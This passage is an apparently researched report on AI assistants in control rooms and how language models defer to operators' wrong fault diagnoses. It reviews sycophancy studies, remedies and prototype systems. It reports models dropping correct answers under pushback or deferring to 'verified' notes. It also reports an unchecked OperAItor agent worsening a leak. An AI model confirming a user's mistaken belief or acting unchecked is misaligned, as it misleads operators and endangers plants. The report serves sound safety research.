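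The effect was several times larger when a model was close to undecided, although about half of the largest totals still came from questions on which it was certain. Pressure also shifted the model's answers to yes-or-no questions towards "no" in general, which could look like deference to an operator who believes there is no leak.

Pushback can also correct a model that was wrong, so its net effect depends on how often it corrects models and how often it misleads them. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that after pushback, the two models switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of the cases where they had been right. The same kind of pushback led them to the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of the cases where they had been wrong.

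Suppose the assistant in the earlier two-cause example behaved like the first of these models. It dissents in 260 cases and is right in 180. If the operator pushes back every time, the assistant withdraws about 75 of its correct dissents but only 10 of its 80 wrong ones. The remaining dissents are right 60% of the time, down from 69%, although most people would expect an objection that survives a challenge to be more reliable. Larger models may well do better, but to find out, a buyer would need to know how often a model withdraws correct dissents and how often it withdraws wrong ones.

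Giving the model room to reason may help. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models that could not finish reasoning behaved as if they had one general tendency to change their answers, so suppressing capitulation also suppressed self-correction. When models had enough room, the two tendencies became distinct, and self-correction was the larger effect. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) provides contrary evidence for questions on which the model starts out unsure. With reasoning switched on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the user's wrong belief.

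One possible explanation is that reasoning helps when the model can work the answer out again, and helps much less when the answer depends on recalling a fact. Diagnosing a fault from readings involves both. Operators are also likely to ask about the cases that leave the model unsure.

An operator may repeat a view several times during a disturbance. Kumar and Chopra tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the SYCON benchmark, in which the user keeps asserting a false premise. Among dialogues where a model first rejected the premise, the share in which it later gave in ranged from 25% to 58% across the models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise found more sycophancy in three small, older models when the user gave the wrong opinion over several rounds instead of one.

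*FIGS* (2026) identifies a weakness in SYCON. The simulated user never gives the model a valid reason to change its answer, so a model that ignored every correction, even a technician's report of a loose transmitter cable, would get a perfect score.

### Whose claim it is

An operator's message often repeats somebody else's claims. At Marshall, the night operator could have typed that the analyst had called the leak alarm false. A model that resists users' own opinions may still accept a claim that a user attributes to a specialist.

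Kumar and Chopra compared the effect of a note containing a wrong answer with that of a user asserting it. They took trivia questions that eight models had answered correctly and added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". The note flipped 45% to 88% of the correct answers in seven of the models. In most models it flipped more answers than a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers under either cue. In every open-weight model, "verified" notes flipped the most answers and hedged notes the fewest, so the effect depended on how authoritative the note sounded.

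They also examined the internal activity of four of the open-weight models. In each, they found one direction associated with following a source and another associated with following a user, then removed one or the other. In three of the four, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11 points. A developer could therefore train a model not to defer to users and leave it just as likely to follow a misleading source.

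Earlier models seemed to favor the user's claims over retrieved documents. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, wrote pairs of nearly identical passages that gave different answers, then put one in the user's message and the other among retrieved documents. Models such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2 followed the user's passage more often, in extreme cases by a factor of three. The newer *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models sided more often with an ostensibly reliable source than with the user who contradicted it. The difference could come from the change of models or from how the passages were labeled, because Li and colleagues did not describe either passage as verified.

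*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that the same suggestion changed models' answers much more when the prompt attributed it to human experts instead of friends or other language models, and that larger unanimous groups had a stronger effect. Telling an assistant that the whole shift agrees might therefore influence it even if everyone on the shift had read the same gauge. Asking a model whom it trusts does not replace testing it, because stated trust and behavior can differ. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but tended to bet on the algorithms, even where the humans had performed better.

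In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models flawed directives from managers. Some models challenged the flawed assumptions, and others tended to comply.

Stating a claim outright can help an assistant that is able to check it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), users asked 27 AI agents to act on a record, and a search could show that something else depended on it. In runs where the search found such a dependency, the agents went ahead about two thirds of the time when the user gave no view. When the user wrongly said that nothing depended on the record, they went ahead between a quarter and a third of the time, even though their own search had refuted the claim. The agents apparently learned from the false statement what to look for. An operator who types "the transmitter is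 failing because it has drifted low all week" likewise gives the assistant a reason it can compare with the trend.

### Seven models and an outside diagnosis

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) reports the test closest to a control room. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed faults from written summaries of sensor data. Three of the five datasets concerned bearings in rotating machines, one came from a semiconductor etching tool, and one from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant.

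Each model answered each case three times. The first two prompts were identical and contained only the evidence, and the third added an outside diagnosis. The repeat baseline is how often a model's answer changed between the first two prompts. Without it, Kim could have mistaken ordinary instability for the influence of the outside diagnosis.

For the chemical plant, the models had to decide whether each of 150 simulated runs showed normal operation or one of five faults, such as a lost feed stream or a sticking cooling-water valve. The outside diagnosis came from a specialist tool, a conventional statistical classifier trained on 300 other runs. Its wrong diagnoses were real errors, whereas Kim scripted the wrong advice in some of the other datasets.

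On average, the models were right in 64.67% of runs unaided and 77.43% with the specialist's label. The specialist alone was right in 83.33%. The label helped the models a lot, but a plant would have done 5.9 points better (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0) using the specialist alone. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right in 92.76% of runs.

In 295 of the 1,050 answers, the specialist was right and the unaided model was wrong. After seeing the right label, the models still gave a wrong answer in 140 of these cases (47.5%), which Kim calls missed corrections. In 99 other cases, the unaided model was right and the specialist was wrong. After seeing the wrong label, the models switched to a wrong answer in 15 of these (15.2%), the harmful acceptances. The repeat call did not produce the specialist's wrong label in any of the 99 cases, so instability does not explain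 the copying.

With an operator in the specialist's place, a harmful acceptance is a false confirmation, and a missed correction is a false dissent from an operator who was right. Sycophancy tests mostly look for false confirmation. If a developer reduced it by making the model harder to persuade, the model would score better on those tests but might often contradict competent operators. The earlier arithmetic showed that when operators are nearly always right, most of an assistant's dissents are already false.

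The ratio of 140 to 15 exaggerates how much more the stubbornness would matter. The models had about three times as many opportunities to miss a correction, because the specialist was more accurate than most of them. In Kim's study the model's answer was also final, whereas an operator can overrule the assistant. A needless objection may require only a quick look at a second gauge, but false confirmation can lead the operator to keep the pumps running.

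The averages also hide large differences between models. The last two columns below come from one of the bearing datasets, where Kim told each model that an engineer who had inspected the equipment suspected a particular fault, which was the wrong one. They show the share of correct diagnoses each model lost after this advice, minus the share it lost when Kim only repeated the question.

| Model | Plant: kept a right diagnosis against a wrong specialist | Plant: accepted a right specialist's correction | Bearings: lost to the engineer's wrong suspicion, general data | Same, with fault-specific data |
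|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 of 15 | 9 of 25 | 50% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 12 | 56 of 58 | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 14% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 of 12 | 29 of 46 | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 15 of 15 | 9 of 47 | 67% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 of 15 | 30 of 58 | 21% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 13 of 15 | 22 of 46 | 43% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 gave up most of its correct diagnoses in the plant test and hardly any in the bearing test, while Qwen 3.8 did the reverse. The counts are small, and Kim cautions against comparing the sizes of the effects because the prompts differed. The plant prompt attributed the advice to an "external diagnostic advisor" under a heading that marked it as not physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. Still, a model that resists wrong advice in one setting may not resist it in another, so a general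 ranking could be of little help in judging a plant's own assistant.

In the bearing tests, some of the models' switches to the engineer's diagnosis were also reasonable. With the general data, the models were right only about 41% of the time, and they had no way to know that the engineer was fictional and wrong. Someone with such weak evidence should probably give weight to a colleague who has inspected the machine. Kim's prompts did not state how reliable the advisor or engineer was, which a good diagnostician would want to know.

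A small check used real equipment data from the etching tool. Three models made 23 correct diagnoses in total and changed six of them to a wrong fault that "the process engineer" suspected. None of the six changed on the repeat call.

In all five datasets, the outside source was a tool or one scripted sentence. No operator argued back, insisted or offered new facts, so the study is better evidence of how models weigh a second opinion than of how they respond to a person under stress.

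### An agent that treats the user's theory as a hypothesis

Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, designed an agent to keep a user's guess from being treated as evidence. It first separates what the user observed from what the user suspects. For example, it treats "The pump hums but does not start" as an observation and "I think the non-return valve is faulty" as a conjecture. The agent may add the suspected fault to its list of possible causes, but may not count the user's suspicion as evidence for it.

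Several calls to a language model then share the work. A Diagnostic Reasoner interviews the user one question at a time and proposes a cause. A Hypothesis Investigator makes its own list of causes from the problem description and gives each a weight *w*. After each informative answer, it estimates how compatible the answer is with each cause *i*, turns that estimate into a factor φ, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

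new *wᵢ* = *wᵢφᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ wⱼφⱼ*

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, but the factors are the model's rough judgments. Marozzo and Liò therefore let one answer change the odds between two causes by at most a factor of two. If the user does not know the answer, the weights stay the same.

A Counterfactual Investigator agent looks for observations that would weaken the leading cause. When the Reasoner and the Hypothesis Investigator disagree, this agent generates a question whose answer should distinguish their explanations. When they agree, it checks for a rival cause that no question has yet tested. The Reasoner's diagnosis stands unless the Hypothesis Investigator cites an observation that favours a different cause and a separate step verifies the citation.

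Marozzo and Liò tested the agent on 100 solved problems from mechanical, electrical and hydraulic forums. A simulated user answered its questions from the original thread without seeing the solution. Grades ran from 0 to 100, with full marks for identifying the right component and the right failure. The agent averaged 79.2, compared with 72.8 for the same model when it could reason and ask questions without this structure, and 67.3 when it answered immediately. Gemini 3.8 Flash served as the agent, the simulated user and the grader, which could have favoured some styles of answer. The agent also led by 6 to 8 points on two other models.

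They then removed one part at a time:

| Part removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2 |
| Weight updates | 78.5 |
| Adding new causes during the interview | 76.5 |
| Final comparison of the two diagnoses | 76.0 |
| Follow-up questions | 75.0 |
| Search for contrary observations | 74.0 |
| Structured investigation | 72.8 |

The weight formula contributed little. Most of the benefit came from keeping a structured set of rival causes, challenging the favoured one and asking more questions. Those questions, about five per case, take time. Ten technically trained people who tried the agent preferred it overall but rated it lowest of four versions for time efficiency. An operator in an alarm flood might not answer the questions.

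In the most relevant test, which was much smaller, Marozzo and Liò ran ten cases with and without a plausible but wrong conjecture from the user. The conjecture lowered the mean score from 80 to 76 and the number of exactly correct diagnoses from six to five. The agent selected the suggested wrong cause in two of the ten cases. The right cause appeared anywhere on the agent's list in one fewer case with the conjecture than without it, so the conjecture may have influenced which possibilities the agent considered as well as its final choice.

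With two failures in ten cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The ten cases were not a random sample, and Marozzo and Liò do not report how much the paired scores would vary between identical runs. More importantly, they did not give the same conjectures to an ordinary prompted model. That model might have adopted the wrong cause in two cases or in eight, so the result cannot show that the architecture provides any protection. The component tests don't provide this comparison either, because they used problems without an added conjecture. The design is promising enough to justify running the comparison, which would be easy to do.

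### Which remedies worked, and what they cost

A remedy can fail by leaving the model deferential or by making it reject correct information, and researchers have not always tested for the second failure. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes an early test, in which a user tentatively suggested the right answers to 1,000 questions that older open models had answered wrongly. The researchers concluded that simply training models to be sceptical of users can make them reject the truth. Models trained with the paper's own method, which trains their reasoning instead, accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of the valid corrections, depending on the model.

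Kumar and Chopra lowered one model's agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2% by removing an internal direction, but the technique had much less effect on most of the other models. They did not test whether the altered models could still benefit from correct sources. That test would be essential for an assistant that has to read instruments and maintenance records.

Telling the model not to defer is easier, but the results are mixed. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, such an instruction raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points. In the simulated chemical plant, Kim told the models that their own reading and the specialist could both be wrong, and that they should not automatically defer to either. Harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161, and overall accuracy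 did not improve. *Room to Reconsider* describes a similar trade-off for short replies, and Kim's models had to answer with only a label. However, when Kim gave four of them more reasoning effort and a larger output limit, they still missed about half of the corrections.

Asking the model to reason through the opposite assumption has worked better. In *SWAY* (2026), this counterfactual reasoning brought measured sycophancy close to zero. Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence for or against a claim, as it should. Claude Haiku over-corrected on some question sets and leaned against users who sounded moderately or very sure. In a control room, an assistant that did this would be most likely to disagree with the most confident operators, who may often have good reason for their confidence.

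Turning the user's statement into a question may also help. O'Brien reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reduced sycophancy by having the chatbot do this. Software could do it automatically, so that "the transmitter is failing" reaches the model as "is the transmitter failing?" But the question would still be only about the transmitter, so an accurate answer could leave out the leak.

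*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes another approach, in which an agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. Kim tried a cruder version in the plant by reminding each model of its own unaided diagnosis. Harmful acceptances fell to zero, but the models missed 215 of the 295 corrections, and accuracy dropped to 72.2%. The reminder contained only a label, with no indication of how strong the evidence for it had been. A record of evidence and confidence might avoid the problem, but developers should check this by measuring missed corrections.

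Kim's most encouraging result came from giving the models better evidence. For the bearings in the table, Kim replaced general vibration statistics with measurements at the frequencies that particular faults produce, and explained which fault each frequency indicates. Among cases the models could already diagnose from either version of the evidence, the average share of correct diagnoses lost to wrong advice fell from 34% to about 10%. Regrouping the plant's measurements by subsystem, without adding new information, did not help.

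This remedy can also cause false alarms. On another bearing dataset, fault-specific evidence cut missed faults from 48.3% to 0.6%, but the share of healthy bearings that the models reported as faulty rose from 26.1% to 87.5%. In a control room, such an assistant would often disagree with operators who had correctly concluded that nothing was wrong.

The remaining option is to let the assistant check the information it is given. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the code assigned to an item and planted a record with a wrong one. The model could decline to answer, but it gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the record was labelled as unchecked. A note in a shift log could mislead an assistant in much the same way, just as the diagnosis of "column separation" passed from one shift to the next at Marshall.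 In a separate run, the model had a tool that looked up the correct code. It used the tool in all 144 trials and made no errors.

This was one model on one artificial task, and the tool was always right, which a plant's instruments are not.

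## Assistants in use and on trial in grids, pipelines, water systems and plants

Those tests used prepared questions, and nobody used the answers to run a plant. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, now uses an assistant daily, mainly to review requests to take equipment out of service. The assistants that diagnose faults are still research prototypes run on simulators. In their accounts of the five main systems below, the developers describe no test in which an operator started with a wrong diagnosis.

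These systems are for electricity grids, nuclear plants and chemical plants, so they don't show how many pipeline or water companies use such assistants. A controller's opinion could not change the leak alarms at Marshall and San Pedro Bay, but an assistant that takes questions in plain language receives that opinion along with the data.

### Outage reviews at the California grid operator

CAISO also oversees the reliability of the grid across much of the western United States, and owners of power stations and lines there send it their outage requests. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel by an executive at the software company OATI, reports that CAISO receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. OATI and CAISO built a set of AI agents called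 Genie to help with the reviews, and it is now in production.

One agent analyses the next day's requests overnight and flags anomalies. A second answers questions about operating procedures and past outages, with citations. A third monitors critical outages and alerts staff to emerging problems. Staff make the final decisions.

Much of the work happens in advance, although Khuhro describes the setting as a live control room. Planning for an outage can begin 90 to 120 days ahead, so a reviewer who doubts Genie's output usually has time to check it. The monitoring agent works closer to real time, but Khuhro describes it as raising alerts, not explaining what caused a disturbance.

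Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* gives an outside account of the trial in July 2025. One of Genie's agents read the free-form notes attached to requests and flagged possible discrepancies, while others found similar past outages or the relevant paragraphs in long procedures. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur said the company was "not really doing predictions here". Most notes presumably describe planned work, but some requests follow an unexpected fault, and their notes may contain somebody's guess at the cause. The tests with "verified" notes showed that a language model can give such a guess too much weight.

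A tool that only retrieves documents can still accurately answer a one-sided question. An operator who believes a protective relay has tripped a line by mistake may ask for the procedure on faulty relays. A citation makes that page easy to verify, but it does not lead the operator to the page about real faults on the line.

The published results are mostly about speed. Genie analyses the 500 or more next-day requests in under eight minutes, and looking up a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes. Saving time was one of the pilot's purposes. CAISO's technology chief told Enlit World that freeing up operators' time and improving their awareness of the grid could make a real difference, and Latitude Media reports that review time was the first measure of success.

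An audience member asked the panel how to test for critical events that a model misses. According to Khuhro, the panel recommended comparing the model's output with classical methods, validating the model separately for each use and each area of the grid, and keeping people as a second line of defence. The first two are good advice, but the third depends on what people do with the time they save. Forty hours for 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each. If reviewers start reading only the requests that Genie flags, nobody will catch the ones it misses. CAISO could check for this by having reviewers examine a random sample of unflagged requests without seeing Genie's report.

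### Grid tools from the US national laboratories

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is developing eGridGPT, a language model system for grid control rooms. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents its alarm dashboard, SEA-IT, which runs an AI model on local computers instead of in the cloud. During a disturbance, operators most need help with alarms, so this tool is closer to fault diagnosis than Genie is. In the slides, Choi gives no test results and does not say whether an operator can enter a working hypothesis.

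They do list obstacles, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data from the people who train models, and the possibility that a model may never have trained on the extreme events that matter most. Both could make an assistant more likely to confirm a wrong diagnosis. A model trained on few real disturbances will probably favour the most common explanation, which is also likely to be the operator's first guess.

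NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists other uses for AI in running a grid, including forecasting, predicting outages, training staff and spotting anomalies. Of these, only spotting anomalies is close to diagnosis.

The US Department of Energy has larger plans under the Genesis Mission, its programme for AI in science. In February, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) described a proposed national AI platform that would support grid operators in real time. NLR leads the project, with Argonne and Oak Ridge as co-leads and six more laboratories helping. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that by July the mission was funding tools for grid operations and operator support. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* describes related work on foundation models, which are large, reusable models trained on grid data.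 They could help detect anomalies or assess the state of the network.

Argonne National Laboratory describes its research prototype, GridMind, as a co-pilot for operators' decisions. The laboratory reports that in its own tests GridMind consistently gave correct results and clear reasoning, even with different underlying models. Correct answers to well-posed problems would not show how GridMind responds when an operator's question assumes a wrong diagnosis.

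Some developers want assistants to filter information as well as interpret it. Data centres can change their demand faster than people can respond, and a researcher quoted by PNNL (2026) in July argued that operators therefore need tools for "data triage". Filtering would help in an alarm flood, but it could also hide a contrary reading before the operator has formed any diagnosis, and the operator would not know what was missing.

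At the panel that Khuhro describes, PNNL's Alex Anderson presented a design in which AI agents fetch grid data in a standard format and call conventional power-flow software, which calculates how electricity will move through the network. The agents can then rerun the standard safety calculations on any action they recommend. PNNL chose this structure partly because language models tend to invent types of data that do not exist.

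The agents' steps follow the recognition-primed decision model, a theory that experts decide how to act by recognising a familiar kind of situation. That should make their reasoning easy for operators to follow, but an assistant that takes the same steps as the operator from the same cues may also make the same mistakes. The power-flow calculation is a more independent check, but it mainly tests the action, and a switching plan that is safe for the network can still rest on a wrong diagnosis of what failed.

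### Chat and error prediction in nuclear plants

Nuclear companies use language models mostly away from the control room, for example to search reports of past events. Bye warns that if the same search tool starts giving operators live advice, plants should treat it as part of the control loop and hold it to the stricter requirements that apply there. AI engineers may be content with 94% correct answers, but engineers in nuclear process control are used to failure rates of around one in a million.

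Bye suggests that a plant could still use AI safely if its safety case relied on conventional backup systems. That is easier to arrange for an AI that controls equipment automatically than for one that advises an operator. A misled operator can interfere with the backup, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency water supply.

Idaho National Laboratory has considered a chat interface for VIPER, a tool that diagnoses the condition of plant equipment so that staff can plan maintenance. In the 2025 proposal by Yamani and colleagues, users could ask about sensor data, work orders and condition reports in plain words, or submit a plant schematic. The chatbot could check its answers against stored reports and show how confident it was, and the team had begun experimenting with colour coding. A confidence display would help only if the user's opinion did not affect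 it, because a rating that rose whenever the operator sounded sure would make false confirmation more persuasive.

NuHF-Claw, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, adapts to the operator in another way, by predicting when the operator is likely to make an error (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *NuHF-Claw*). A neural network uses 33 plant measurements to diagnose the event that started the disturbance. Another part then works out which screens and buttons each step of the corresponding procedure requires. A simulated operator, built on a psychological model of memory and attention called ACT-R, goes through those steps to estimate how long a person would take and where they might become confused. Meanwhile, a language model takes up to two and a half minutes to estimate the chance of human error from the circumstances.

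A final stage combines these estimates. When the risk is low, the system may help the operator move through the screens. When it is high, the system may only explain the risk and suggest actions, which the operator must approve.

The errors the system predicts come mainly from workload and complicated screens. One sequence in the test procedure, for example, needed 11 interactions in a row. The simulated operator follows the steps that the system has mapped out, so it does not represent an operator who has misdiagnosed the fault. Someone calmly carrying out the wrong procedure might show few signs of overload. The approval rule protects the plant from bad advice by the machine, but it protects less against an operator's mistake, because the same operator whose error the system predicts must approve the action.

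Xiao and colleagues write that automatic diagnosis eliminates the errors people make in manual fault diagnosis. But the network can also be wrong, and an operator who disagrees with it still has to decide which diagnosis to act on.

In their experiment, which did not involve such a disagreement, graduate students carried out a reactor shutdown procedure on a simulator, with a reward for speed. The paper gives the number of students as three in one place and six in another. Six fits better with the three hours of recordings, since each student took 20 to 40 minutes. The predicted times closely matched the recorded ones, and questionnaires supported the workload estimates. These results are some evidence that the system can predict how hard a procedure is to carry out. They do not show that it improves operators' performance or that it would detect a misdiagnosis.

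### OperAItor: evidence for and against each fault

OperAItor comes closest to an assistant that could challenge a diagnosis. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built the open-source software at Imperial College London around a simulation of a hypothetical acetone plant. The plant has eight automatic controllers, 22 alarms and 11 protective interlocks, which override other commands when a reading passes a danger limit. The paper, *OperAItor*, is mostly about how to check the corrective actions that a language model proposes, but the system has to diagnose the fault first.

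A statistical monitor compares 42 values with their normal pattern every half minute. The values include the controllers' outputs as well as the measurements, because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Three abnormal results in a row confirm that something is wrong.

The diagnosis agent, a language model, then receives the values that deviate most, the active alarms, the state of the pumps, any controllers at their limits, recent trends and the estimated time until the plant reaches a limit. It ranks possible faults from a catalogue. For each, it must specify whether the fault lies in a sensor, an actuator, other equipment or the process itself, and list the evidence for and against it. It must also propose checks an operator could make to tell the candidates apart.

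Those checks matter because different faults can look alike at first. Vyas and Mercangöz found, for example, that the early symptoms of a restricted gas vent were easy to confuse with those of a pressure sensor that reads too low. An independent pressure gauge would tell them apart, because it would disagree with the main sensor if the sensor was faulty and agree with it if the vent was restricted.

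Vyas and Mercangöz scored the ranking in 20 scenarios, at the moment the monitor first confirmed a fault:

| Method of diagnosis | A true fault ranked first | A true fault in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that compare symptoms | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The smaller language model did about as well as the fixed rules. Half the scenarios contained two or three faults, and naming any one of them counted as correct. A top answer could therefore be true but incomplete, like the Halden crews' first explanations. The perfect scores in the last column are a good reason to show an operator three candidates instead of one.

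Vyas and Mercangöz scored only the ranking in each diagnosis. Their results therefore do not show whether the evidence listed against a fault was sound, or whether the proposed checks would have distinguished the candidates. An operator with a wrong diagnosis would need that evidence and those checks most. In 400 of the 500 runs that tested corrective actions, the fixed rules made the diagnosis, so those 400 runs are not evidence about the language model's diagnoses either.

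### What a closed catalogue leaves out

The diagnosis agent may name only faults in its catalogue, which stops it from inventing faults and lets testers go through every entry. But a true fault always appeared in the top three, so the scenarios did not test the agent on faults missing from the catalogue.

If a fault were missing from its catalogue, the assistant would have to rank the listed faults that looked most similar. It would then contradict an operator who had correctly identified the unlisted fault, and it might confirm the mistake of an operator who had settled on a listed one, with supporting evidence. At Crystal River, a catalogue would have helped only if someone had thought to include the stuck spray valve.

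Combinations of faults are also hard to list, because the simulator's 18 kinds of fault make 153 possible pairs. A ranking of single faults can include both faults in a pair, but an operator may read it as a choice between them.

A developer could test for this weakness by removing one fault from the catalogue, causing that fault in the simulator and checking whether the agent reports that nothing on the list fits. The agent would need a "none of these" option to give that answer.

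OperAItor also leaves out the operator. No one gives its diagnosis agent a working hypothesis, so the agent's accuracy does not show whether it would keep a correct diagnosis after someone typed in a wrong one.

### What happened when OperAItor acted

Without any agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended with the plant stopping. Agents prevented many of these stops, mostly by starting a spare pump, but they sometimes made things worse. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the distillation column leaked. An agent whose actions nobody checked lowered the drum's target level, so the plant withdrew liquid even faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes when no agent intervened.

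In follow-up trials on six of the failed scenarios, two models received more information about the process, including the contents of the drum. In several trials they still proposed sending more liquid from the drum back to the column while the drum was draining. Better evidence had made Kim's models harder to mislead about bearings, but these failures show that an assistant can receive contrary evidence and not use it.

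Asking a language model to review its own proposals was also unreliable. In one set of runs with GPT-5 nano, the plant stopped in 9 scenarios without a review and 11 with one. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, it stopped in 13 without a review and 15 with one. In the other runs, the review made almost no difference. Each configuration ran only once per scenario, so a difference of two could be chance. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that two calls to the same model may share errors, so a plant should not count a second answer from the same model as an independent opinion.

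Another method of checking treated the model's own diagnosis as an untrusted hypothesis that could not serve as evidence. The software recorded measurements, alarms and pump states in a trusted log, and every proposed action had to cite evidence from trusted sources. Stops fell from 13 to 7 for Llama 3.2 3B but rose from 7 to 8 for Qwen3 8B. The method also changed the prompts and the planning, so Llama's improvement may not have come from the log. Still, developers could apply the same rule to an operator's stated diagnosis, much as Marozzo and Liò's agent treats a user's guess.

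A third method tried each action on a simulated copy of the plant before carrying it out. The copy started from the plant's true condition, including the hidden fault. In a real plant, that condition would have to be estimated from sensors, so a faulty sensor could make the copy inaccurate as well as mislead the operator.

The simulation also paused while the agents worked. With Mistral 7B, a decision checked on the simulated copy took an average of 405 seconds, nearly as long as the time between the failure of one pump and the plant's automatic stop, which was about seven minutes. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but a good diagnosis doesn't help a crew that has to act before it arrives.

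### Which systems would receive a wrong diagnosis

The five systems differ in whether they receive the operator's opinion at all.

| System | Stage | Reads | Receives the operator's explanation? | Returns | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | In production | Outage requests and notes, past outages, procedures | If someone types it in the chat or a note | Flags, alerts, cited passages | Discrepancies in requests |
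| SEA-IT | In development | Alarms | Not described | Alarm dashboard | Not described |
| VIPER chat | Proposed in 2025 | Sensor data, work orders, reports | If it is part of the question | Explanations of plant data | Cross-checks against reports proposed |
| NuHF-Claw | Simulator prototype | Measurements, screen actions, procedures | No | Diagnosis, suggested steps | Warnings about the risk of an action |
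| OperAItor | Simulator prototype | Measurements, alarms, pump states, trends | No | Ranked faults, corrective actions | Listed for each fault |

Genie takes questions in plain words but mostly retrieves and flags information. NuHF-Claw and OperAItor diagnose faults but do not take the operator's opinion as input. The VIPER chat would combine conversation with diagnosis, the combination most exposed to sycophancy, but it is meant for maintenance, where users have more time to check its answers. The clearest danger would come from adding a chat window to a live diagnostic tool, which a developer could do with a small software change.

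### Records and adoption

Regulators have started to examine how much utilities rely on AI. In September, Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that New York regulators saw utilities' increasing use of AI as creating new risks to critical infrastructure. A month later, Wilden (2026) described in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* how utilities were using AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody could audit, were limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, but investigators would need that information after an assistant confirmed an operator's mistaken diagnosis.

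Khuhro lists traceable answers among the features of OATI's approach, and Genie shows reviewers the evidence behind its recommendations. Such citations record what an answer used but not necessarily what the assistant read and left out, and the omissions are what matter when it has accurately answered a one-sided question.

OperAItor's newer version stores every complete exchange with the language model so that researchers can replay it. In a control room, an investigator could use a record like this to rerun an exchange with the operator's opinion removed. The investigator would also need the same version of the model, the readings from that time, and repeated runs of the original exchange to measure how much the answers vary on their own.

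Utilities may be slow to produce this evidence. Roberts (2026), in *Why can't utilities innovate?*, says that every utility wants to be the third to try a new grid technology, which helps keep such technologies stuck in pilots. A utility that waits for others will learn what they chose to measure, and Genie's published results cover time saved but not whether the assistant agrees with operators who are mistaken.

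User feedback alone will not fill the gap. According to Khuhro, developers learn from operators' daily use where Genie needs to improve. Operators can report an obviously wrong answer, but one that supports a mistaken diagnosis will seem right at the time. To find those cases, a utility would have to review the stored exchanges after establishing what really failed.

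## Ways for an assistant to disagree, and what trials of each have found

The developers of Genie, OperAItor and the other systems have not reported testing how to tell an operator that a diagnosis is wrong, but researchers in medicine, air traffic control and group psychology have tried several similar approaches. An assistant can diagnose the fault before it sees the operator's view, criticise the operator's diagnosis afterwards, or list the evidence for and against each explanation. It can also suggest a check that would distinguish between the explanations, routinely argue the opposite case, or call in a second person. Nobody seems to have compared all six designs on one task, let alone in a control room.

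### A diagnosis made without the operator's view

*Sycophancy*, a page in an online wiki on AI in nuclear plants, recommends that operators consult the assistant before they state a conclusion, so that the assistant has no opinion of theirs to defer to.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reading a doctor's diagnoses first changes an AI's own. Seventy US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The doctors gave three diagnoses, and the AI was supposed to list five independently. In a sample of 29 cases per group, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had read them first and in 3% when it had not.

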